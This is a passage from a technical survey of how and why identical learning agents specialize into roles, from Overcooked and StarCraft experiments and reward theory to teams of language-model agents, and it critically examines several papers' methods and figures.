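**The large survey.** The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens, which combined 14 floor plans with various sets of workstations and five soup recipes. In each kitchen, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained five pairs from different random starting points and kept the pair with the highest reward. About 75% of the kept pairs were specialists, meaning their Jensen-Shannon divergence was at least 0.5. Most pairs scored near one end of the scale, with 49% above 0.9 and 22% below 0.1.

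Pairs specialized more in kitchens with one pot (average divergence 0.77) than in those with two (0.57), while the total number of workstations made no significant difference. They also specialized more in narrow kitchens, with average divergence rising from 0.61 in the most open third of the range to 0.86 in the most cramped third.

The effect of recipes was less regular. Soups with one ingredient averaged 0.54, those with two 0.73 and those with three 0.67. The variety of ingredients may matter more than their number, since three-onion soup averaged 0.59 but soup with two onions and a tomato averaged 0.77. A tomato comes from a different pile, so it adds a task that one cook can take over.

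The correlation between S and divergence averaged −0.49, so pairs tended to specialize less when parallelizability was higher, but S accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was not statistically significant in three of the 14 floor plans. Mieczkowski and colleagues also used S to classify pairs as specialists or generalists. They were right 74.2% of the time, slightly less than the 74.9% they would have gotten by labeling every pair specialists. The classification still provided some information, because 46% of the pairs it labeled generalists were generalists, compared with 25% of all pairs.

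Pairs tended to specialize more in larger kitchens, which made the comparison less clear. The second experiment therefore used only 5-by-5 grids, with 48 layouts, three recipes and ten random starting points for each combination. The share of specialist pairs fell to 58%, and the correlation between S and divergence strengthened to −0.67.

Adding a second pot cut the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28 and raised the average reward from 14.9 to 18.9. The average divergence was 0.75 in the floor plan with a long divider and between 0.30 and 0.40 in the other five.

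This time, sorting pairs by S was right on 90.9% of the cases held back for testing. The correlation is better evidence, because the published accuracy and precision figures are exactly what one mistake in a test set of 11 cases would produce.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also report that results in standard benchmarks closely match their formula at its two extremes. At one extreme is a set of StarCraft battles in which any number of agents can act at once, and at the other is a simple world of moving particles in which each place has room for only one agent.

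In their third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested why kitchen size mattered. They enlarged a kitchen in six steps without changing the best way to cook in it. In one version, the agents could walk on the added squares. In the other, the added squares were out of reach, so only the grid that the agents' networks had to process got larger. The researchers did ten training runs for each combination of size, version and recipe.

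For three-onion soup, the most rewarding strategy at every size was for both cooks to do everything, which gives a divergence of 0. These are the averages:

| Kitchen | Divergence, reachable squares added | Reward | Divergence, unreachable squares added | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.31 | 13.7 | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9.8 | 0.99 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 9.5 | 0.89 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 8.0 | 0.66 | 8.2 |
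| 5 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.48 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 8.3 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| 7 (largest) | 0.75 | 6.7 | 0.71 | 6.5 |

In every enlarged kitchen, agents specialized more and earned less than in the smallest one. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that specialization kept growing with kitchen size even when agents couldn't reach the added squares, but their correlations support continued growth only when the added squares were reachable. The correlation between size and divergence was 0.75 with reachable squares and −0.04 with unreachable ones, where divergence jumped as soon as the grid grew and then drifted back down. Some of these averages are also unreliable, because in several kitchens only five or six of the ten runs produced agents that did anything useful.

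Specializing may not explain all of the lower reward. Agents that have learned badly also waste steps. In kitchens with unreachable squares, pairs at size 2 were about twice as specialized as pairs at size 5 but earned slightly more. For one-onion soup, reward did not fall reliably as kitchens grew. The safest reading is that larger grids made three-onion soup harder to learn, and that agents often became specialists when they learned it poorly.

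### Specializing can be the easier thing to learn

Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that agents specialize in large kitchens because a specialist has less to learn. A cook who only fetches onions needs to learn one good route, while a generalist has to learn every station and the routes between them, and this difference grows with the size of the kitchen.

Once one cook has learned only to fetch onions, its partner does best by cooking and serving, and neither gains by changing alone. Two generalists would serve soups faster, but both cooks would have to learn their missing skills before the pair improved, so they can stay specialized indefinitely.

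So a high divergence is much better evidence of what agents learned than of what the task called for. To show that specializing was the best strategy, researchers would have to compare the pair with the strongest generalists they could produce for the same kitchen, perhaps by writing them by hand or by penalizing agents for differing. Likewise, a team of generalists does not show that the task favors generalists, because the team may have missed a better split, as OpenAI Five's heroes did when they crowded into one lane.

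### When the reward favors different behavior

Amir and colleagues start from a simpler situation with no kitchen, no walking and no time. Each of N agents has one unit of effort to spread over M tasks. An *inner rule*, T, turns the efforts that the agents put into one task into a score for that task. An *outer rule*, U, then combines the task scores into the team's reward. With r_ij as the effort of agent i on task j, the reward is

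R = U(T(r_11, …, r_N1), …, T(r_1M, …, r_NM))

Both rules treat all agents and all tasks alike, and more effort never lowers the reward. The question is how much a team gains if its members can spread their effort differently. Amir and colleagues call this the *heterogeneity gain*:

ΔR = (best reward when agents may differ) − (best reward when all agents must do the same)

The gain can't be negative, because agents that are free to differ can also behave identically. A gain of zero means that identical agents can do as well as any team. Specialists might do just as well or much worse.

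Whether a team does better with specialists depends on whether its scoring rule rewards uneven or even effort. Suppose two agents put a total of 1 unit of effort into a task. If the score is the sum of their squared efforts, it is 1² + 0² = 1 when one agent does everything and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when they split the work equally. If the score is the sum of the square roots of their efforts, an equal split gives about 1.41 and concentrating the work gives 1. With total effort fixed, a rule is *Schur-convex* if the score never falls when effort becomes more uneven, and *Schur-concave* if it never falls when effort becomes more even. A plain sum is both, since it depends only on the total.

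The main results are:

- If the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the outer rule rises with every task score, then ΔR is positive, unless the only best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into one task.
- If the inner rule is Schur-concave, ΔR is zero.
- If the task scores always add up to the same total, a task without any effort scores zero, and the outer rule is strictly Schur-convex, then ΔR is also zero.

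The proof of the first result shifts effort between agents while keeping each task's total the same. Suppose four agents each spend 75% of their effort on task A and 25% on task B, so that A gets 3 units and B gets 1. The totals are the same if three agents work only on A and the fourth works only on B. Effort on each task is then as uneven as it can be, so a strictly Schur-convex rule gives both tasks a higher score. If the score is the sum of squared efforts, A's rises from 2.25 to 3 and B's from 0.25 to 1. The proof of the second result evens out effort instead, since giving every agent the average of all the agents' allocations in any plan never lowers a task's score.

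The outer rule determines whether covering several tasks is worth it. Suppose the four agents' task scores are sums of squares, and the team's reward is the sum of the square roots of the two task scores. Identical agents earn 2 whatever they do. Two agents on each task score 2 per task, for a reward of √2 + √2, or about 2.83, a gain of 0.83. If the reward were the sum of the two task scores, four agents on one task would earn 4 and no split could beat that, which is the exception in the first result.

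Suppose two agents have to find two lost objects. One searcher is enough for each object, so a task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it. The team needs both objects, so its reward is the smaller of the two scores. Two identical agents who split their effort evenly between the objects get 0.5, while two specialists who each search for a different object get 1. With M tasks and at least as many agents, the gain from specializing is (M − 1)/M. The theorem's strict conditions don't cover rules built from a plain maximum and minimum, so Amir and colleagues work these cases out separately.

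In the Colonel Blotto game, a classic model of contests such as elections, a team gains nothing from specialists. Several allied colonels spread troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent, and the side with more troops wins each battlefield. One colonel sending 100 soldiers therefore has the same effect as two sending 50 each. If soldiers from different colonels fought less well together, 100 soldiers from one colonel would be more effective than 50 from each of two, and the team would do better by giving colonels different assignments, unless the best plan was to send everyone to one battlefield.

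Specialists can also do badly. If a table and a sofa each take two people to carry, the score for each task is the smallest effort either person puts into it, so neither piece moves when each person works on a different one.

### Testing the theory with learning agents

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams in which all agents shared one network and teams in which each agent had its own. They built rewards from all nine combinations of an inner and an outer rule, where each rule was the minimum, average or maximum.

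In the simplest test, four agents chose once how to spread their effort over four tasks. When the agents could split their effort, the theory predicted a gain of 0.75 for two of the pairings, and the trained teams reached 0.69 and 0.72. When each agent had to pick a single task, the trained teams exactly matched the three predicted gains of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

With eight agents and eight tasks, teams with separate networks did worse than teams with a shared one under two of the rules, by 0.75 on average in the worst case. Both rules gave a reward only when all agents chose the same task, and agents with separate networks took longer to converge on one. The disadvantage disappeared with more training, but it would remain for a designer with a limited training budget.

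The theory doesn't model movement, so the next test included it. Two agents moved around an open area with two goals, and their effort on a goal increased as they got closer to it. Under the reward that required one agent per goal, separate networks had an advantage of 0.21 over a shared network. Agents with a shared network went to the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks diverged sharply, each going to a different goal. An outer average with an inner maximum gave an advantage of 0.12, although with a large spread between runs, and no other pairing gave more than 0.01.

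In a game of tag with two chasers and two runners, the theory again predicted which three rewards would favor separate networks. The advantage was largest when the team was rewarded only for catching both runners. Results were noisier with eight chasers and three runners. The two rewards predicted to favor separate networks did so, by 1.24 and 0.11, and the three control rewards did not.

Amir and colleagues also used a search program to adjust the reward to make the advantage of separate networks as large as possible. The program started from neutral rules, and over 13 runs it moved toward inner rules that reward uneven effort and outer rules that reward even task scores, consistent with the theory.

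When agents with a shared network could sense each other, they began to behave differently from one another, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. This limits what we can infer from the performance of separate networks.

These tests confirm that learners can find the behavior the theory identifies, but the designers wrote the rewards in the form the theory covers. Rewarding agents only when they cover both goals comes close to specifying a division of labor. This reward doesn't determine which agent goes to which goal, so the roles can still be emergent, but the designers built in the need for them.

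### Switching, skills and space

Amir and colleagues apply their rules at each moment, whereas Mieczkowski and colleagues measure divergence over the whole game. If two agents take turns fetching and cooking, with one fetching whenever the other cooks, they count as different in the first theory but as generalists in the second. A positive ΔR therefore shows that a team should divide the work at each moment, but not that any agent needs a lasting role.

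The loss from switching jobs would connect the two, because it discourages agents from trading jobs repeatedly, but neither theory has an explicit term for it. Mieczkowski and colleagues include walking time in the length of each subtask, but S does not count the steps a specialist saves by staying at one station. In the theory of Amir and colleagues, a strictly Schur-convex inner rule can stand in for the loss from divided attention, since it yields less for the same effort when agents share a task. But the rule depends only on current efforts, so it does not penalize changing jobs from one moment to the next.

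Both theories also assume that agents are equally capable. Mieczkowski and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Amir and colleagues build it in by requiring that the reward stay the same when agents trade places. Neither theory therefore covers Dota 2 heroes, which have different abilities, or agents that get better at a job by doing it. Improvement through practice is a familiar argument for specialists in human work.

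The largest difference concerns space. An Overcooked soup earns the same reward in a cramped kitchen as in an open one, yet pairs specialized more in the cramped ones. A theory based only on reward would miss this unless its inner rule took the kitchen into account. The rule can easily account for a pot with room for only one cook, because a second cook's effort there adds nothing, much as when only the largest effort counts. A corridor is harder, because the delay depends on where each cook is standing at that moment. Amir and colleagues leave open how an environment's changes over time interact with the shape of the reward.

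## Experiments on why identical learners take different roles

The theories of Mieczkowski and colleagues and of Amir and colleagues predict when a team should divide its work, but not which agent should do which job. If two agents are identical and see the same thing, neither has a reason to take one job and leave the other to its teammate. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem to a single-move game in which two agents each choose job A or job B at the same time. The team scores 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one.

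If both agents run the same network on the same input, they choose A with the same probability, p. The chance that they cover both jobs is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where they succeed half the time. Two agents with assigned jobs would succeed every time.

The odds of covering every job fall quickly as the team grows. If n agents each choose one of n jobs, there are nⁿ possible combinations of choices, and n! of them cover every job. Agents that choose uniformly at random therefore succeed with probability n!/nⁿ, and no other set of probabilities shared by all the agents does better. For four agents, the probability is 24/256, or about 9%.

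### Breaking the tie

An identity input or separate weights can break the tie, because one agent can then learn to always choose A and the other to always choose B.

Identical agents can also use memory to divide two jobs, A and B, if they can try more than once. They choose at random each round until they cover both jobs, then keep those jobs. Each random round succeeds half the time, so they need two rounds on average. One agent then remembers doing A and the other remembers doing B, which distinguishes them as an identity input would. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analyzed repeated games of this kind in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), where players have no common names for their options and use earlier rounds to tell the options apart.

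In larger teams, it matters what the agents can see. If they only learn that the team failed, everyone has to choose again. If they can see who took which job, an agent that was alone on its job can keep it, and the others can choose among the remaining jobs. This saves a lot of time:

| Agents and jobs | Chance of covering every job in one round | Average rounds if everyone chooses again | Average rounds if an agent alone on its job keeps it |
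|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9% | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4% | 26 | 3.5 |

Agents can also avoid the tie by choosing in turn, if each one sees what the agents before it chose. Fu and colleagues found that teams of four trained this way used all 24 successful combinations, while agents with separate weights that chose simultaneously always settled on one. Acting in turn lets a team divide its work without giving any agent a lasting role, but the agents have to communicate their choices during play.

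### Shared and separate weights

Learning can break or reinforce the tie between the agents, depending on whether they share weights. If agent 1 chooses A with probability p and agent 2 chooses A with probability q, the team's average score is p + q − 2pq. Reinforcement learning moves each probability in the direction that raises this score. The slope for agent 1 is 1 − 2q, so agent 1 moves toward A whenever agent 2 leans toward B.

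Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.51 and agent 2 at 0.49, and each moves by a tenth of its slope at every update. The gap between them grows by 20% per update, and after 22 updates one agent always chooses A and the other always chooses B. With separate weights, a tiny accidental difference turns into a complete division of labor. With shared weights and the same reward, p and q have to stay equal, and the slope of 2p(1 − p) pushes the probability back to 0.5.

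Fu and colleagues proved that independent learners can reach a perfect split in this game and that agents with one shared policy can't. They also tested a version that plays out over time, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places. Only one can cross at a time, so the other has to step aside. The agents lose reward for every moment they are away from their goals, and the best possible score is −0.48. Agents with an identity input or separate weights reached that score in all three training runs. Agents with shared weights and no identity input averaged −0.64.

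Two methods based on *value decomposition*, QMIX and QPLEX, did much worse on the bridge, at −1.18 and −1.48. In value decomposition, each agent learns its own estimate of how good its actions are, and the team's best plan has to be the one in which every agent picks the action it rates highest. Fu and colleagues show that this rule can't describe the game with two jobs. If agent 1 prefers A, the rule implies that no plan in which it chooses B can be the best, although B for agent 1 and A for agent 2 is just as good as the reverse. If neither agent has a preference, the rule implies that all four combinations are equally good. A wrong estimate can still lead agents to choose different jobs, so this doesn't prove that such methods always fail.

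**Larger games.** Fu and colleagues also compared three kinds of team on ten battle maps from StarCraft, a strategy game in which each agent controls one soldier. Here are the median win rates from six training runs on four of the maps:

| Map | Shared weights with identity input | Shared weights without it | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m (five identical soldiers against six) | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
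| 6h_vs_8z (six identical soldiers against eight) | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| corridor | 100% | 92.6% | 82.2% |
| MMM2 (ten soldiers of three types) | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) also reports the figures with an identity input and with separate weights, as evidence that teams learn better when they share weights. The middle column shows that on 5m_vs_6m this depended on the identity input, because sharing weights without one was worse than not sharing them at all. Teams did well there when the agents pooled their experience in one network that also received each agent's identity.

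According to *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first experiments with parameter sharing date from 1993, and researchers first used identity inputs with it more than 20 years later. The StarCraft results suggest that this small addition can matter a great deal, but it made no real difference on MMM2, where differences between soldiers already let the network distinguish many of them.

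Separate weights did at least as well as an identity input in five of six soccer drills. Each drill involves only a few players, and Fu and colleagues think separate networks do worse in large teams because there are more weights to train and each network gets less experience. In hide-and-seek, too, separate weights only slowed learning.

Win rates alone don't show whether an identity input helps agents specialize or just stops them from all making the same mistake at once.

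In one of the battles that Fu and colleagues describe in detail, two soldiers that chose their actions one after the other stood still and took turns shooting at a single enemy. The enemy moves toward whoever shot it last, so it kept turning back and forth and never reached either of them. The soldiers clearly divided the work, but both did the same job overall, so neither had a role of its own.

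*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the loss from forcing agents to share one network grows exponentially with the size of the team. Suppose agents 1 to 5 must all do one job and agents 6 to 10 must all do the other, but either group can do either job. If the agents share a network, see the same thing and have no identity input, the best they can do is each pick a job at random with equal probability. Only two of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes succeed, so the team scores about 0.2% of what it could.

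A compromise is to share weights only within groups of agents. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SePS (Christianos and colleagues, 2021), which assigns agents to groups using a model of how the environment changes. This should help when agents have different bodies. If two agents are identical, though, the model provides no basis for putting them in different groups, so the tie remains.

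### Individual and team rewards

In the late 1990s, Tucker Balch tested how reward affects diversity in teams of robots. The robots had the same ready-made skills and learned when to use each one. *Learning Roles* (1997) reports that in simulated soccer, robots that each received their own reward converged on identical policies, while teams that shared a reward tended to develop different behaviors.

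But diversity did not always help. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Balch found that individual rewards produced both the best performance and the least diversity. This fits the theory of Mieczkowski and colleagues, since robots that collect objects can work side by side without getting in each other's way much and so have little reason to specialize.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, varied the reward more finely, using Cleanup, the game of apples and a polluted river that the language-model agents played. Eating an apple earns 1 point and cleaning earns nothing. Apples grow only while waste covers less than 40% of the river, and they grow faster the cleaner it gets. Six agents learned from their own experience under four arrangements, and teammates always received the average of their team's rewards. Radke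 and colleagues ran eight trials of each. These were the most common results:

| Arrangement | Apple pickers | River cleaners | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 2 | 4 | High |
| Two teams of three | 4 | 2 | Highest |
| Three teams of two | 4 | 2 | Highest |
| Six individuals | 5 | 1 | Lowest |

The six agents that all shared one reward divided their work, but they assigned too many agents to cleaning. In two trials, three picked and three cleaned, which was still one cleaner too many. A conflict of interest can't explain this, because all six would have earned more with four pickers and two cleaners.

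Credit assignment is a more likely explanation. An unnecessary cleaner still gets a sixth of every apple the others eat, so it is rewarded even though its work is useless, like the hider that spins in a corner while its teammate builds the shelter. In a team of two, an agent gets half a point for each apple it eats rather than a sixth, so it can learn the value of picking more easily. Radke and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

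With three teams of two, one pair did no cleaning and relied on the other two pairs to do it. Rewards were less equal than with two teams of three, although the total was about the same.

Among the individuals, one agent cleaned and five ate the apples that its work produced. This is also specialization, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be high, but few apples grew. Stable differences between agents therefore don't show that they are cooperating, since here five agents were exploiting one.

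Which agent became a cleaner changed from trial to trial, as we would expect if chance decides the roles. This made the trials hard to average, so Radke and colleagues show the full split for only one typical trial of each arrangement. Counting how often each split occurred would have been more informative.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, note that agents in earlier work on Cleanup also divided the work clearly when they solved the game by rewarding or punishing each other. In their own method, agents learn how much of their reward to give away. For example, an agent might end up with 60% of its own reward and 20% of each of two teammates' rewards. The method treats these proportions as the agent's role. It also adds a training objective that makes an agent's role easier to infer from its behavior, so the designers don't rely on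 the game's reward alone.

### Adding an incentive to have a role

ROMA and R3DM both start from QMIX with shared weights and add objectives that push agents to behave differently.

**ROMA** works like this:

1. A network looks at what an agent currently observes and produces a probability distribution over points in a three-dimensional space. The agent draws one point at random, and this point is its role.
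2. Another network converts the point into the weights that the agent uses to choose its actions, so agents with nearby points act in similar ways.
3. A third network tries to guess the role from the agent's past observations and actions. The first added objective rewards the system when the guess matches. This keeps roles from changing too fast and ties them to behavior over time.
4. The second added objective compares every pair of agents. Either one agent's role must fit the other's past behavior, or a separate network must rate their behavior as different. The objective also keeps the number of differing pairs small, so that the team doesn't end up with a role for every agent.

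Training minimizes the usual error in predicting the team's reward plus these two objectives, each multiplied by a coefficient. The agents earn no extra reward, but the added terms directly change the network weights.

When the researchers removed both objectives, the team never won on MMM2. The objective in step 4 mattered more than the one in step 3, which improved performance only slightly when used alone.

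The comparison doesn't test whether roles need help to emerge. The reduced system still drew random points and built networks from them, which makes little sense for a team that has no use for roles, and it did worse than plain QMIX on two of three maps. Testing whether roles arise unaided would have required measuring specialization in the plain QMIX teams.

On MMM2, the roles followed the soldiers' types. The team's one medic, which can heal the others, separated from the rest first, and the two kinds of fighter later separated from each other. The network that rates differences in behavior on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.96 for pairs of different types and 0.08 for pairs of the same type. So the method mostly recovered differences already built into the game.

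On a map with ten identical soldiers, each soldier's job depended on its position at the start of the battle and on its health later on. The healthiest soldiers moved forward to draw fire while injured ones shot from behind. This report counts only stable patterns as roles, and these jobs changed whenever a soldier's health did, so they are better described as divisions of labor that the team rearranged as the battle went on.

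**R3DM** gives agents a bonus for having distinct roles. It works in four steps:

1. A network summarizes each agent's history, and the method sorts the agents into a fixed number of clusters based on these summaries. Each cluster is a role.
2. Training pulls an agent's role description closer to the histories in its own cluster and pushes it away from the others.
3. The first part of the bonus measures how much an agent's role affects its choices. The method takes the action probabilities that the agent has with its own role and compares them with the average over all the roles that its teammates currently have.
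4. The second part of the bonus comes from two models that predict what the agent will observe next. Only one of them knows the agent's role. The bonus is larger when knowing the role improves the prediction.

The method adds up these bonuses for all the agents and combines them with the team's reward.

Step 3 rewards agents for acting differently from each other in the same situation. For example, if one agent attacks 90% of the time and retreats 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse, their average policy is 50/50. Each agent's bonus, before weighting, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If both agents attacked 90% of the time, the bonus would be 0. The bonus depends only on the difference between the agents, so they would receive it even if acting differently did not help the team.

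The value 0.37 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two agents, apart from the base of the logarithm. Here the designers are rewarding the same quantity that researchers use to measure specialization, so it would not be surprising to find that the agents specialized.

Goel and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than those of earlier role-based methods on the hard StarCraft maps. They illustrate the result with a battle in which one soldier lured three enemies away while the rest of the team split into two groups and beat the weakened opponents. The closest competitor, ACORM, is R3DM without the bonus, so the comparison shows that the bonus helped the system win. But ACORM also has built-in pressure toward roles, so the experiment does not show how much the agents would have specialized without any such pressure.

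The bonus may also help for reasons mostly unrelated to roles. Agents rewarded for behaving differently try more things, and Goel and colleagues credit part of the gain to better exploration. Their method computes the bonus by predicting only one step ahead. Predicting two steps ahead made no significant difference, and predicting five or ten made performance worse, probably because prediction errors build up. This makes it harder to attribute the gain to long-term roles. Final win rates on one map were also statistically indistinguishable with anywhere from two to eight roles, although the team learned fastest with three.

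Another possibility is that these incentives partly compensate for a weakness of the underlying method. Both systems use value decomposition, which can't represent the simplest tie between two jobs. In the soccer drills, Fu and colleagues compared their teams with CDS, a value-decomposition method that rewards agents for being different. Their teams, which had either an identity input or separate weights but no diversity reward, did better than CDS in five of the six drills. The exception was a simple two-player drill, which CDS won about 87% of the time and the better of their two methods won 53% of the time. Perhaps a diversity bonus is most useful when the base method has trouble telling agents apart.

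### Early luck and competition

A rival explanation is that identical learners specialize because they compete. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), eight learners predict things like the weather, cryptocurrency prices and city traffic. Each learner can use any of five prediction methods. Conditions can change between rounds, such as from a rising market to a falling one, and different methods work best in different conditions.

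In every round, each learner picks a method based on its past successes, with some randomness. The learner with the best result wins, and only the winner learns. It becomes more confident in the method it used, and its tally of wins shifts toward the current condition.

In Li's example, two learners pick the same good method in a rising market. Random noise adds 0.07 to one result and subtracts 0.02 from the other, so the first learner wins the round. The win makes it slightly more likely to choose that method the next time the market rises, and so slightly more likely to win again, while the other learner gains nothing. After 500 rounds, different learners specialize in different conditions.

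Li measures specialization with an index that is 0 when a learner's tally is spread evenly over all conditions and 1 when it is all on one. The index averaged 0.75 when learners received a bonus in the condition where they had won the most, which is another built-in incentive to specialize. Without the bonus, it fell to 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. Competition alone therefore seems to produce some specialization, but the bonus accounts for more than half of the main result.

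Even the smaller figure may overstate specialization. Without the bonus, the tally only records where a learner has won and doesn't affect what the learner does. Because recent wins count for more, a lucky streak can make a learner look like a specialist. The comparison with random choosers corrects for some of this, but not for streaks that come from real skill at several conditions.

Li also reports that standard multi-agent methods specialize much less. But two of them, QMIX and an older method called independent Q-learning, have the same scores to three decimal places in all four areas tested. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to match this closely, which suggests an error in the comparison.

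The theoretical argument also has a problem. Li claims that when there are more learners than conditions, no situation is stable if two learners have the same specialty, because one of them would gain by moving to a less crowded specialty. The proof mistakenly subtracts one competitor from the new specialty when the learner arrives, instead of adding one. Suppose eight learners are spread evenly over four equally valuable conditions. Each shares its reward with one other learner and expects half of it. A learner that moved would share with two others and expect only a third. No learner gains by moving, so the situation is stable even though every learner has the same specialty as another.

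More importantly, the learners aren't a team. With a shared reward, two agents that choose the same job both lose, because the other job goes undone. In Li's system, when two learners choose the same method, one wins and the other learns nothing, but the population is no worse off. The learners also do the same task at the same time, so no one needs anyone else's work. Li finds that the population does 26.5% better than learners that all use the single best method, but a single learner that switched methods as conditions changed might do just as well. Li acknowledges that the experiments lack this comparison.

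Early luck matters in both settings, however. In the game with two jobs, a starting difference of 0.02 was enough to decide who did what, without any competition. The shared reward made the difference grow because each agent did better by doing what its teammate didn't. In Li's system, the difference grows because only the winner gets to practice. When Radke and colleagues made six agents compete by letting them keep their own apples, the agents specialized but earned less than under any other arrangement.

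## Teams of language models

Unlike the agents in Overcooked and hide-and-seek, language models have learned from human text what a tester or a lead engineer does, and they can give each other jobs in words. One copy of a model can therefore break a tie between two jobs by telling another copy which one to take. This makes it easier for a team to have roles, but harder to find out where the roles came from, since they could come from the designers' instructions, from training on the shared reward or from the human text.

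### A chief agent and its hires

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as a small company. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, belongs to the company General Reasoning and has 120 billion weights, of which about 12 billion are active at a time. An attempt at a task goes like this:

1. One copy of the model, the chief agent, reads the task and plans a team. It decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight, and writes a job title (such as "Data Engineer") and a job description for each.
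2. Each specialist is another copy of the same model. It receives its title and description as text and starts working.
3. The agents share files and a message board. Each can also read the full log of what a teammate has read and written.
4. The chief agent can hire and fire throughout. The attempt ends when the chief agent finishes, the task ends or time runs out.

All the agents have the same weights, so a specialist differs from its teammates only in the text it has received. Its job description works like an identity input that also specifies the job. The specialist's role is set by instruction, but the chief agent that wrote the instruction is also on the team and learns from the same score. The designers didn't choose which jobs the chief agent assigns, so a habit of assigning certain jobs can emerge during training.

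During training, all members of a team receive the same score. Sixteen teams attempt the same task, and the training algorithm compares their results. Suppose eight teams score 1 and eight score 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each successful team gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failed team gets −1. The algorithm applies a team's number to every token (word fragment) its members wrote. A specialist that did nothing useful on a successful team therefore also gets +1, like the hider that spins in a corner.

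Credit assignment is harder here than in hide-and-seek because an attempt can run to millions of tokens. Zarov and colleagues averaged over many attempts, using 200 groups of 16 for each update at first and up to 900 groups later. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, say they avoided the problem by training only the agent that plans the work and keeping its helpers' weights fixed.

The designers also set a time limit, which started at 2 hours and rose to just over 5. Only reward earned before the deadline counted. Without a deadline, a single agent that did everything in sequence could earn as much as a team that worked in parallel, so agents would have little reason to divide the work.

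### What the setup favored

The designers set a random limit of zero to eight hires for each attempt, and reduced a team's reward for every hire it could have made but didn't. The number of specialists is therefore not evidence that the agents hired because teamwork helped.

This penalty may have affected the specialists' jobs as well as their number. A chief agent that has to create eight specialists needs eight jobs to assign, and if one copy can write most of a program, testing and reviewing are obvious jobs for the others. The penalty didn't depend on job titles, so the model still learned which ones to assign, but a chief agent that was free to create only two specialists might have left out the reviewers.

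The designers also supplied the top of the hierarchy, including a tool that specialists use to report to the chief agent. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained the model on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the imposed structure, these examples and human habits in the original training text could all have influenced the roles. Human text can explain why the model knows the title "Lead Engineer", but it cannot by itself explain why the model used the title more often as training went on.

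### How the jobs changed

Over 200 updates, the teams came to assign different jobs. Zarov and colleagues also checked for the same changes on benchmarks that were not part of training:

| Measure | Early in training | End of training | On benchmarks outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires who are lead engineers, in software projects | about 1% | 11% | titles with "lead" rose from about 2% to 8.2% |
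| Attempts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% | 64–87% by the end |
| Software plans that give each agent a component | 71% | 36% | fell from 62% to 17% |
| Software plans in which one agent builds and others test and review | 22% | 49% | rose by 21 percentage points |

Lead engineers differed from their teammates in behavior as well as title. In software teams with at least three specialists, the others read the lead's log 15 times as often as another teammate's and messaged the lead 3.3 times as often. Leads made twice as many productive tool calls as the other specialists and used 6.5% of their calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest.

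The lead mostly built rather than managed, despite its title. In one attempt, a team was writing a chess engine, and its lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing. The remaining failures fell into three areas (rules for a chess variant, the search for checkmates and speed), and a different teammate was already working on each. This is a clear division of labor, since the parts add up to the whole task. The lead keeps its role for one attempt, and the next attempt starts with new copies of the model.

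**Peer review.** Longer attempts alone could account for most of the increase from 40% to 67% in the share of attempts with at least one review. The average attempt lasted 1.3 hours at the start of training and 2.5 hours at the end. If reviews happened at random at a constant rate of 0.39 per hour, the share would be 1 − e^(−0.39 × 1.3), or 40%, at the start and 1 − e^(−0.39 × 2.5), or about 62%, at the end.

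Two other measures are better evidence that the agents reviewed more. The number of tokens they used for reviews per hour of activity rose from about 900 to 2,900, and the share of hires with a reviewing title rose from 13% to 26%. Neither should rise just because an attempt lasts longer.

The reviews were sometimes useful. In a mathematics task, a reviewer disproved a colleague's claim with a counterexample, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. In a chemistry task, a reviewer mistook a ring of four carbon atoms for a ring of three, and the original author had to correct the reviewer.

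These figures come from 7,906 attempts by teams to build a program from scratch in 15 environments. Another language model sorted the teams' plans, and its labels agreed with a human check 95% of the time. Agents divide the labor both when each builds its own component and when one builds while others test and review. But if "writing code" counted as one kind of action, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be low for the first arrangement, where everyone does the same kind of work, and high for the second.

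The theory of Mieczkowski and colleagues suggests a reason for the shift. Agents editing the same program can interfere with each other's work, and making one agent responsible for the code may reduce that interference. The teams also shifted toward verification in other areas. In research tasks, for example, the share of hires assigned to verification rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the share assigned to research fell by 10.9.

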